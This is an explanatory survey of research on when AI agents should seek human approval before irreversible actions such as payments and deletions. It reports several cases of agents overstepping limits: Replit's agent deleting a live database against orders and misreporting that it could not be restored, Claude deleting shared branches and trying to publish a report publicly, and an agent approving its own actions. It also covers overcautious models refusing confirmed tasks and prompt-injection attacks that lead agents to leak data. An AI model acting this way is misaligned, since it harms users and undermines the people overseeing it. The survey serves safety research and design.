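The limit did not apply to confirmations that a service's rules required. A booking agent could likewise have a limit of two or three optional questions, with the payment check not counted. Otherwise, an agent that had used up its questions on seats and meals would pay without asking.

Questions may also be easier for the traveller than approvals, because she already knows which day she wants to fly. None of these studies tested questions against approvals with real users. Questions can't catch every error, because an agent asks only when it is uncertain, and it isn't uncertain when it has clicked the wrong date by accident.

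### When mistakes are permanent and the agent is learning

An agent that acts for the traveller over many years could learn from her answers and ask less often. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study whether this is possible when some mistakes are irreparable. In most learning methods, the agent tries different actions and sees what works, which is acceptable only if no single mistake does too much harm. In the paper's model, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what to do.

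The agent's score in each round is its chance of avoiding disaster, and its overall score is the product of these scores. Multiplying the scores accounts for the way small risks build up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds.

In the worst case, an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate forever or face near-certain disaster, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. But both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can fall towards zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) pursues the same two goals where the agent's actions can permanently change its surroundings.

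These results concern the long run and don't establish how many payments an agent should check with the traveller before it stops asking. Unlike the traveller, the mentor always answers and never gets tired. But the results suggest when fewer checks would be reasonable. If she books the same train every Monday, the agent may soon have enough examples to pay without asking. A first booking with an unfamiliar airline is different, because a long record of successful train bookings is little evidence that it is safe.

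All of these calculations depend on estimates of how much harm the next action could do and whether anyone could undo it. If the agent mistakes a non-refundable fare for a refundable one, even a correct formula will put the check in the wrong place.

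## Telling irreversible actions from routine ones

The same type of action can be harmless in one setting and irreversible in another. An agent that relied on a list of dangerous types that included payments, deletions and messages but not searches would therefore stop for approval too often and still cause some losses.

### Why the type of action is not enough

The command "git reset --hard" discards recent changes to a programmer's files, which is harmless if a copy exists elsewhere but can destroy a day's work if not. "git push" sends code to an online repository, which is routine when the repository belongs to the programmer's team but a leak when it is public. Anthropic has therefore given Claude Code's automatic reviewer more context. Before a command that could discard work, the reviewer is shown whether there is unsaved work to lose, and before a push it checks whether the destination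 is public, private or trusted.

Even closing a browser tab is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, typed drafts into web forms, closed the tabs and tried to restore them. Drafts in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in an editor with formatting didn't come back in any of the three. If an agent closes the tab with the traveller's half-written complaint to an airline, you can't tell from the name of the action whether she has lost the draft.

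Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what recovery would take. Here they are with examples from the trip:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Searching for flights | Act |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Editing her private itinerary | Act, then tell her |
| Compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Buying a ticket with a $150 change fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
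| Hard to recover | Someone else's help, or unlimited effort | Misspelling her name on a ticket that only airline staff can correct | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing would work | Emailing her passport number to a stranger | Never act without explicit permission |

An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the user can put it back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a file might meet none of these conditions, even if a log shows that the agent deleted it. Sending a message always fails the last one, even on services that let the sender delete the message.

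Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. If the traveller can cancel a ticket free of charge for 24 hours, the purchase may be impossible to undo after that. With such a ticket, a check after payment is better than one before it, because she can read the real confirmation and still cancel for free, though she needs a reminder before the time runs out. The time limit for email is much shorter. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, point out that nobody can unsend a message once some time has passed.

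Undoing an action can leave some of its effects in place, such as a booking fee that the airline keeps, or it can also erase later changes. If an agent changes a shared itinerary, a friend adds a hotel, and the traveller then restores the old version, the hotel disappears along with the agent's change. In the file tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a full copy erased the later edit in all eight cases where someone had made one. A procedure that merged the versions removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

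Even the people who define the classes disagree about them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with help from AI, and Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. A program that sorts actions therefore has no agreed set of correct labels to match.

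### Always, maybe or never

Magentic-UI, Microsoft's prototype for web tasks, has the simplest method. Its developers label each kind of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the agent stops for the user to approve or reject it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so it runs at once. Clicking a button is maybe irreversible, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve each proposed click.

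Sorting actions by type, such as scrolling or clicking, removes pointless approval prompts before scrolling, but almost every important action on a booking site is a click. Since opening a menu and paying $2,000 are both clicks, the model still has to make nearly all the important decisions about when to ask for approval.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the prototype in 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions, and none of the attacks worked. But the agent also ran in an isolated environment without the user's passwords, and the user had to approve any new plan. The test therefore can't show how often the guard alone would miss a dangerous click, and the study didn't measure its false alarms either. Of the 12 people who tried the system, six thought, reasonably, that it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, since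 the item can be removed. Two others preferred more prompts than necessary.

When the researchers switched the protections off, they got the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. Even a guard that sorts actions well protects nobody if the agent can give the approval itself.

### Rules, context and a fallback

Claude Code's automatic reviewer combines fixed rules with a model. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first applies the user's own rules for allowing, denying or asking about actions. In automatic mode, Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project's folder. The model reviews almost everything else.

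The reviewing model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read, so a malicious page can't address it directly and the agent can't persuade it to make an exception. But without that material, the model can't always trace a detail to its source. In one case at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose a job with a similar name. The reviewing model is designed to block this, because the job might belong to someone else.

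The reviewer model works from a long list of actions to block, such as mass-deleting cloud storage or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It also blocks some deletions when it can't work out what they would delete, until the agent writes out the exact location. The user can lift many of these blocks by giving specific permission. "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a shared project's history, because it doesn't name the branch, the line of work that would lose its history. Sending code or secrets outside is a hard denial, which the reviewer should never approve, so the user must leave automatic mode or run the command herself.

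When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. If nobody is present, the agent continues without the blocked action. Prompting the user leaves some of the hardest cases to people, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, compared with 89% for the reviewer. But users may give more attention to a prompt that appears only after repeated blocks than to one of many routine prompts.

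Anthropic explains in an engineering post how it balanced misses against false alarms in an earlier version. A quick first pass blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real actions in which Claude had gone too far. A slower second pass reconsidered the blocked actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Together, the two passes missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

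In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action would delete something or overwrite history, but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to lose the branch's history.

More context seems to help the reviewer catch attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the reviewer. The reviewer then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The announcement doesn't include a matching false-alarm rate, so the newer version may also block more harmless actions.

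### A gate built from a written policy

JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks every call that changes something, such as a booking or cancellation, without assessing whether the action is reversible. It also checks hand-offs, where a customer-service agent transfers the customer to a person or tells her that nothing more can be done.

Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that handles dates and sums. For a flight cancellation, the questions include whether the customer asked to cancel and whether she has already flown part of the trip. When the agent proposes the cancellation, the code checks the records and a second model, called Kev, estimates the probability that each answer is yes. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or lower. If the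 code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule, the agent gets the reasons and can revise the call, or resubmit it unchanged if it finds no mistake.

After two such blocks, JevAct lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked. This would be risky before a payment, as would the similar rule in LivePlan. Handing the decision to a person, as Claude Code does, would be safer.

Of 260 airline calls, 101 were wrong and 159 were right. Kev's questions caught 32 of the wrong calls and blocked only two of the right ones. Another 42 wrong calls failed none of the questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for. For example, a booking for the 10th could follow every airline rule even if the customer had asked for a different day.

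Much of the improvement came from the code. In a single trial with GPT-4.1 on airline tasks, success rose from 50% without the gate to 57% with the questions alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Making GPT-4.1 reconsider every change once, without checking anything, gave no improvement, but doing the same with gpt-oss-120b helped as much as the full gate.

The hand-off check is meant to flag steps that the agent should try before giving up. In phone-support tasks, it flagged 319 of the 533 steps that were still necessary and 193 of the 245 that weren't. An unnecessary step may take the customer only a few minutes, so the company can tolerate many more false alarms here than before a purchase.

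These are the error rates for the three methods:

| Method | Test | Bad cases missed | Good cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI's guard | 24 attacks on the whole system | Not measured separately | Not measured |
| Claude Code's reviewer (earlier version) | 52 real actions that went too far, 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| JevAct's questions | 260 airline calls | 68% | 1% |
| JevAct's hand-off check | Steps left at 609 hand-offs | 40% | 79% |

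The tests differ too much to rank the methods. Claude Code's reviewer looks accurate here, but it did much worse on the ambiguous requests that Yang and colleagues gave it.

The tests also measure how well each method stops actions that a user or a policy would forbid, not how well it recognises irreversible ones. The traveller's payment may be what she asked for and break no rules, but it's still worth checking before the money is sent.

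### Refusing whatever can't be undone

An agent could also avoid irreversible actions altogether. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a program that blocks any change it can't find a way to undo. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. Before a change, the program looks for a series of steps that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1. If *w* is the person's confidence in an entry and *l* is the share lost in reversing it, the scores are:

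| How the step reverses the change | Score |
|---|---|
| Exactly | *w* |
| Exactly, but only under some condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| At a loss | *w*(1 − *l*) |
| Not at all | 0 |

The whole series gets the lowest score of any action in it, and the program blocks anything below 0.8. If *w* is 1 and the loss is the $150 change fee on a $2,000 ticket, *l* is 0.075 and the score is 0.925, so the agent may buy the ticket. A non-refundable ticket scores 0, so the program blocks it.

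On airline tasks, blocking raised the average scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two stronger ones did worse. On shopping tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21. This is probably because customers often want something irreversible, such as cancelling an order, and an agent that refuses can't complete the task. Kang and colleagues caution that task scores don't measure how much harm the program prevented. Their software can ask for confirmation instead of refusing, which would suit the traveller better, but they compared only the version that refuses.

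### Making actions reversible instead

Sometimes it is easier to make an action reversible than to determine whether it already is. An agent can save an email as a draft, move a file to a bin instead of erasing it, or back up a database before changing it. Patil and colleagues made an early case for this approach in 2024, arguing that people find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action, so an agent should often act first and let the user undo what it did.

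GoEX, a system by Patil and colleagues, has several ways to reverse an agent's actions or limit their damage. For a database, it can hold changes open until the user commits or cancels them. For files, it can keep earlier versions. Where no undo exists, a language model suggests one, and for files and databases GoEX can first test the action and its undo in a separate environment. For email, Patil and colleagues suggest saving a local copy before deleting a message. They also want online services to offer dry runs, which preview an action without carrying it out. If nothing can reverse an action, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

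A language model can suggest the wrong way to undo an action. For example, deleting a chat message reverses sending it only if the agent deletes the right message. A company that wants a guarantee that an undo will work has to supply its own tested pairs of actions and undos.

Later systems delay the effects of a whole task. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent changes copies of the files, while outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon then checks all the changes and messages together, including where their contents came from. If they pass, it applies the changes and sends the messages. If they fail, it discards both.

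Checking an agent's actions together can reveal a problem that no single action shows. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating a service failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each action is reasonable by itself, but the message may pass on the key.

Cordon intercepted all 45 risky tasks in the researchers' test before they did damage. Versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and noticed the other five only afterwards. The researchers built the tasks and those versions of existing defences themselves. The tasks feature the kinds of risk Cordon tracks, so it would probably do less well on unfamiliar kinds. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents with Cordon did about as well as agents without it.

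Cordon also recovered from failed work better than the usual tools. After each of 15 deliberately bad runs, it restored the files and the agent could continue. A standard restore with Git, the version-control program behind the commands above, left a median of 73 differences because it doesn't restore files it never tracked, and the agent could not continue after any of the runs. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15.

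The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

### Messages, secrets and payments

All these techniques depend on controlling the system that holds the result. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy before every destructive action, but only within the system's own domain. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's memory from the state of the world. A program can always delete a payment record from the agent's memory, but doing so does not return the money.

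An outbox can hold a message until someone has checked it, but sending can't be undone once the recipient has read the message. The owner of a leaked password can change it, which stops later misuse but doesn't recover anything a thief has already copied. A passport number is harder to replace. The airline decides whether to refund a booking, so the agent can only prepare it and wait for approval before paying.

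Staging a payment has limits too. A payment held in an outbox produces no booking reference, so an agent that needs the reference to arrange an airport transfer has to stop there. Staging gives the traveller time and a complete booking to review, but she still has to notice the wrong date before the payment is sent.

Actions that look like reading can also leak secrets. For example, a request for a web page can carry private data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see which actions different rules would have stopped. A rule requiring approval before every change caught 18 of 29 harmful actions. Also requiring approval before the agent contacted an outside address, if it had already read data, caught all 29 and raised the number of prompts in 1,209 harmless runs only from 1,895 to 1,904. The 29 include only cases where the researchers could identify the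 harmful action, so these aren't general detection rates.

### Three incidents

Anthropic keeps a log of occasions when Claude went further than a user wanted. In one, a user asked it to "clean up old branches". Claude listed the branches on a shared server, picked some by a pattern in their names and deleted them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Plan approval would have helped only if the plan had specified the branches and the server, since "delete old branches" just repeats the request. A prompt before the deletion, listing each branch, would have given the user a much better chance of catching the mistake. Anthropic designed the automatic reviewer to block this case because the request was vague and the deletion permanent. Even if every check had failed, a saved copy of each branch would have made the mistake easy to undo.

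In another case at Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do. Approving the plan beforehand could not have prevented the attempt, because publishing the report was never part of the plan. Deleting the report after publication might have been too late, because anyone could have copied it. The agent needed a check on the destination just before it sent the file, which a simple program could do. Anthropic chose this example to show its reviewer working, so readers can learn little from it about how often the reviewer fails.

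The best-known case is from July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then reported that it could not restore the data, but a rollback worked when Lemkin tried one.

Nothing outside the model enforced Lemkin's instruction. An approval prompt before any command that touched the live database would have given him a chance to refuse. Giving the agent a separate copy to work on would have protected the live data even if he had approved the command without reading the prompt, and Replit announced that kind of separation afterwards. Claude Code's reviewer takes such instructions into account, but it can lose one when the program shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything the agent must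 never do. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of what is reversible.

### What official guidance asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, their makers will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Those people must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the system too much. The article doesn't generally require people to approve irreversible actions in advance. Its closest rule is that two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. An agent that books holidays would probably not count as high-risk.

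Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations decide which actions need a person's approval. Its examples include irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data and making payments. An organisation that follows it still has to decide whether buying a refundable ticket needs the same approval as buying a non-refundable one.

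## What the reviewer sees and what an approval covers

Even when an agent stops for approval at the right moment, the user can approve something she has forbidden, because the approval prompt leaves out the fact that makes it wrong. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so only the file's history shows that sending it would break her rule.

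An approval can also fail after a good decision if the agent does something slightly different from what the user approved.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Spending limits have the same weakness. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), an agent may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 a day. Three purchases of $90 each stay under the first limit but total $270. A prompt for the third purchase shows $90, so the user can't see that it exceeds the daily limit unless a program tracks and displays the running total.

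*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reports that an agent running on an open model broke a consent rule in 22 of 60 runs by combining actions that were each permitted.

The paper also proves that some violations can't be detected from a single run. Suppose the traveller lets the agent read her inbox but wants it to use only her travel bookings. It reads a letter from her doctor and asks a hotel for a ground-floor room. The request looks like an ordinary preference. Someone would have to repeat the task without the letter and compare the two requests to establish that the first depended on it. A monitor misses all such violations if it examines one run at a time and never flags a run that looks compliant.

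### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better approval prompt helps reviewers catch violations that are visible in a single run. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each one of four displays. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions.

The plainest display had a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth organised the same facts as the log around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact transfer, and stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers could open the logged events behind that statement, but the display didn't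 indicate whether the transfer broke the rule.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Compared with the plainest display, the last one led people to stop 37 more of the 120 unsafe requests but only 7 more of the 120 legitimate ones, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

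Most of this gain came from having the information at all. Organising it accounted for 10 of the 37, and that part is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the facts cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point cut to a 3.8-point increase. The better evidence for organising the facts is that people decided about five seconds faster than with the log and did no worse.

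The 55% for the plainest display may overstate how badly ordinary prompts work. The two simpler displays left out the user's restriction, so some of the improvement with the fuller displays may come just from seeing it. The traveller wrote her restriction herself, so she might remember it, though perhaps not at the end of a long task.

The organised display did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, even though it was meant to make such chains visible. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the display, though these groups are small. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

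### Faster review and false confidence

A clearer display can also make people more confident in a wrong decision. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI or recordings of it.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time and checked its work using its normal step-by-step log. The aquarium task usually went wrong, and the finished result was also wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza and 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. Most participants found the log wordy or repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

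The second study compared the flowchart and the list of requirements and assumptions with a third summary, a short text with links to screenshots. Participants could still open the log. They caught 52% of wrong answers with the text, more than with the flowchart but fewer than with the list. They spent 525 seconds per answer with the list and 390 with each of the others, although the questions differed too.

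For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the log and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged eight answers from a GPT-5 agent, half of which were wrong. They judged four with the log alone and four with the new display.

| | Log alone | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
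| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The second row follows from the study's percentages and average ratings. It means the small rise in correct judgements came entirely from people rejecting fewer right answers. They caught no more of the wrong answers, and they felt surer about the ones they missed.

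Both the time and confidence results are uncertain because so few people took part. The 95% interval for time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Still, even a possible rise in false confidence matters before a payment, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to check again.

The display's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the display by hand and ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if it hadn't. Hossain's display had no ticks or verdicts, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy better than log users' confidence did. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, it would be sensible to show the traveller that the flight leaves on the 10th and leave out any tick beside "Date correct".

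Participants particularly valued the assumptions, because these drew attention to things the agent had not done. For the aquarium passes, the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Only two of the 12 people in the first study noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. A complete record of the agent's clicks wouldn't have helped much, because the agent never clicked the residents' option.

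### Evidence from outside the agent

A display can mislead people if the agent supplies its contents, as the pizza order shows. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a monitor that records the agent's tool calls and their effects and never reads the agent's explanations.

The monitor also tracks where files come from. If *L*(*z*) is the set of sources behind file *z*, and the agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, then

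*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The new file inherits the sources of every file that went into it. This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Before the agent sends a file, the monitor compares the file's sources with the user's rules and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for safety.

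The monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations and 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It found 95% of the violations visible in the action itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. The second figure fell to 64% when part of the record was missing and to 20% when the monitor had no memory of earlier steps.

Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions by itself. For an agent running on a small Llama model, successful attacks fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. Automatic blocking prevented a larger share of the harm than any display did with people, but the comparison is loose because the scenarios differed and the monitor's rules covered the kinds of violation in the test. Hossain and colleagues suggest giving people the "unknown" cases, where their judgement adds most.

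Computer commands need a different kind of evidence because their text may not show what they will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another, depending on each project's settings. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, records what it changes, reads or tries to contact, and gives a model a short report of these effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state.

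The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command would destroy a file, and on 102 otherwise identical tasks in which the same command was harmless. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35% to 94% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless commands. Giving the model a prediction of the effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the real effects reduced both.

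These tests used a model as the reviewer, so they don't show whether a person reading the same report would do as well. Caper also can't rehearse a payment. It switches off the sandbox's network connection because it can't undo anything sent outside the sandbox, so it could show that a program tried to contact the airline but not what the airline would have charged.

### Tying an approval to one action

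Even a well-informed approval protects the user only if it applies to the action the agent carries out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover. For example, OpenClaw displayed a command without some of its arguments and then ran the full version. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For instance, OpenClaw would run a script the user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it.

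Some popular tools for building agents leave a similar gap. LangChain's approval feature matches approvals to waiting actions by their order in the list, and the OpenHands toolkit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the outside world when the action runs. OpenAI's toolkit ties the decision to an identifier for the call and a fingerprint of its arguments. This would block a change of recipient but not an edit to a file the call refers to.

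Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a stricter rule for irreversible actions. The system stores each approval as a record containing the evidence that the reviewer saw. A separate program holds the password or key that the action requires, and it acts only if the record meets four conditions:

- The agent's actual route to the action passed through the required approval.
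- The rules in force are the ones under which the reviewer decided.
- The item is identical to the approved one. The program compares hashes, short codes that change whenever the content does. If the reviewer edited the item, the record covers the edited version.
- If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the circumstances match, the reviewer still has the authority to approve, and the system has made a new record for this use.

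For the trip, the payment program would hold the card details, and the record would contain the flight, the passenger's name, the fare conditions and the total. If the fare rose from $2,000 to $2,600 after the traveller approved the booking, the program would block the payment and send the booking back to her.

Santos-Grueiro requires a single approval to pass the checks on all of these facts at the moment of the action. Suppose the traveller approves the $2,000 fare, approves $2,600 when the price rises, and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still in force and the second names the current fare, so a program that checked each fact separately could let the agent pay $2,600 without permission. In his tests, using a separate program for these checks added less than a millisecond on average, so the delay doesn't justify skipping them.

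Guarded Commits needs more testing. Its path checker was correct on all 999 artificial plans the researchers wrote, but they did no tests with people or a live system. The design also fails if the agent can get the key another way. Coding agents typically run commands in a terminal where they can access the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the payment program or its equivalent. A valid record proves only that someone approved the action, and that person may have been wrong to approve it.

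### Reusing an earlier approval

Bindschaedler and colleagues also used past records to estimate how many reviews a system could skip by reusing earlier decisions. They counted how often the same circumstances recurred and how often the earlier decision differed from the one a person actually made:

| Type of decision | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|
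| Merging code written by agents | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Publishing machine translations | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Accepting writing suggestions | 72.0% | about 38% |

Reuse was fairly reliable where it saved almost no work, but unreliable where it would have saved a lot. One reason is that the researchers matched code by the changes themselves and the test results, but matched translations by the original sentence and language pair, without comparing the draft translation that the person had to judge. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two reasonable people can edit the same sentence differently.

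The same risk applies when a user clicks "always allow". If the traveller approves a £40 train ticket to Leeds and the agent treats this as permission to buy any £40 ticket to Leeds, the agent has ignored the date. An approval can safely cover later actions only if it specifies everything she would want to check.

### Telling an agent to ask or making it stop

None of these checks helps if the agent never stops for approval. A developer can either instruct the model to ask first, or build software that intercepts the action. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared the two approaches using seven models in simulated personnel and server-management tasks. In 120 scenarios, the agent lacked a detail, permission, or confirmation that an earlier step had worked, so it was supposed to pause. In another 24, the user had given it everything it needed, so it was supposed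 to go ahead.

The instruction was mild, telling the model to avoid guessing and, for sensitive operations, to "try to make sure the user actually wants to proceed". The software checked for missing details, had a separate model look for the user's approval in the conversation, and checked afterwards that the action had worked.

| Model | Told to ask: paused when it should | Told to ask: acted when it should | Software: paused when it should | Software: acted when it should |
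|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 79% | 90% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 83% | 88% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 4% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 90% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 63% | 91% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 67% | 88% | 83% |

With the instruction alone, three of the models almost never acted, even after the user had confirmed. GPT-4o completed 1 of the 24 authorised tasks this way, compared with 19 without the instruction and 22 with the software.

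That recovery may not be due to the software. In the software condition, the model was also instructed to go ahead without asking again if the user had already confirmed, which directly addresses the problem the three models had. A fairer test would have included this instruction in both conditions. The instruction can't easily explain the additional pauses, though, because it pushes the model towards acting. There were also only 24 authorised tasks, so each one moves the result by about four percentage points.

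The software condition still failed to record a proper pause in 9% to 12.5% of the scenarios that called for one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute these cases to agents stopping on their own before trying to use a tool. If so, the failures were mostly in explaining the stop and did no harm.

Newer models also need a check outside the agent when the user changes her mind. Santos-Grueiro told agents to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a condition partway through. This is how often three recent models completed the task anyway, with no software to stop them:

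| Model | No signal | Notified of the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

All three models obeyed a notice almost perfectly, so they understood the rule, but two of them usually failed to check for changes that nobody had mentioned. Without a signal, the agent often had no way to learn of a change, which is a reason to have the service that carries out the action check that the approval still holds. In coding tasks where the service did this, the models published nothing to the live site after the approval had ended. In 11 of 12 runs, they instead published to a test site, which they had separate permission to use.

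### What to show before a payment

The traveller needs a prompt that she can read in half a minute. It might contain these lines:

| Line in the prompt | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Your request: direct flight on the 9th, up to $2,000 | The agent is solving a different problem |
| This payment: $1,980, one stop, leaving on the 10th, with her name as typed | A wrong date, route, name or price |
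| Changed since you approved the plan: no direct flights left | An outdated plan |
| Assumed without asking: you can travel on either day | A guess that she can correct |
| After payment: no refund | A permanent loss that she expected to be able to undo |

The evidence is strongest for the first two lines, because unsafe approvals fell when Hossain's participants saw the exact action and fell again when they saw the user's instructions and the agent's history. For this booking, the relevant history fits into the line about changes. If the agent were sending a file, the prompt would also need to list the file's sources.

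The evidence for the other lines is mostly what people say they want. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants asked to see what had changed whenever the agent revised its plan, and a few used the list of assumptions to find errors. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed cared whether an action matched their request and whether they could undo it. Nobody has measured how many mistakes each line would help reviewers catch.

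A detailed prompt is worth the extra reading before a payment but not before a search. Hossain's participants took about 17 seconds longer with the organised display than with the plainest one, which costs 14 cents at $30 an hour. They also stopped 5.8% more of the legitimate requests. If each wrongly stopped request wastes $1 of the traveller's time, the organised display costs about 20 cents per booking. It raised the detection rate by 31 percentage points, so with $2,000 at stake it is worth using if more than about one booking in 3,100 is wrong. If a mistake could be put right for $1, more than half of the actions would have to be wrong.

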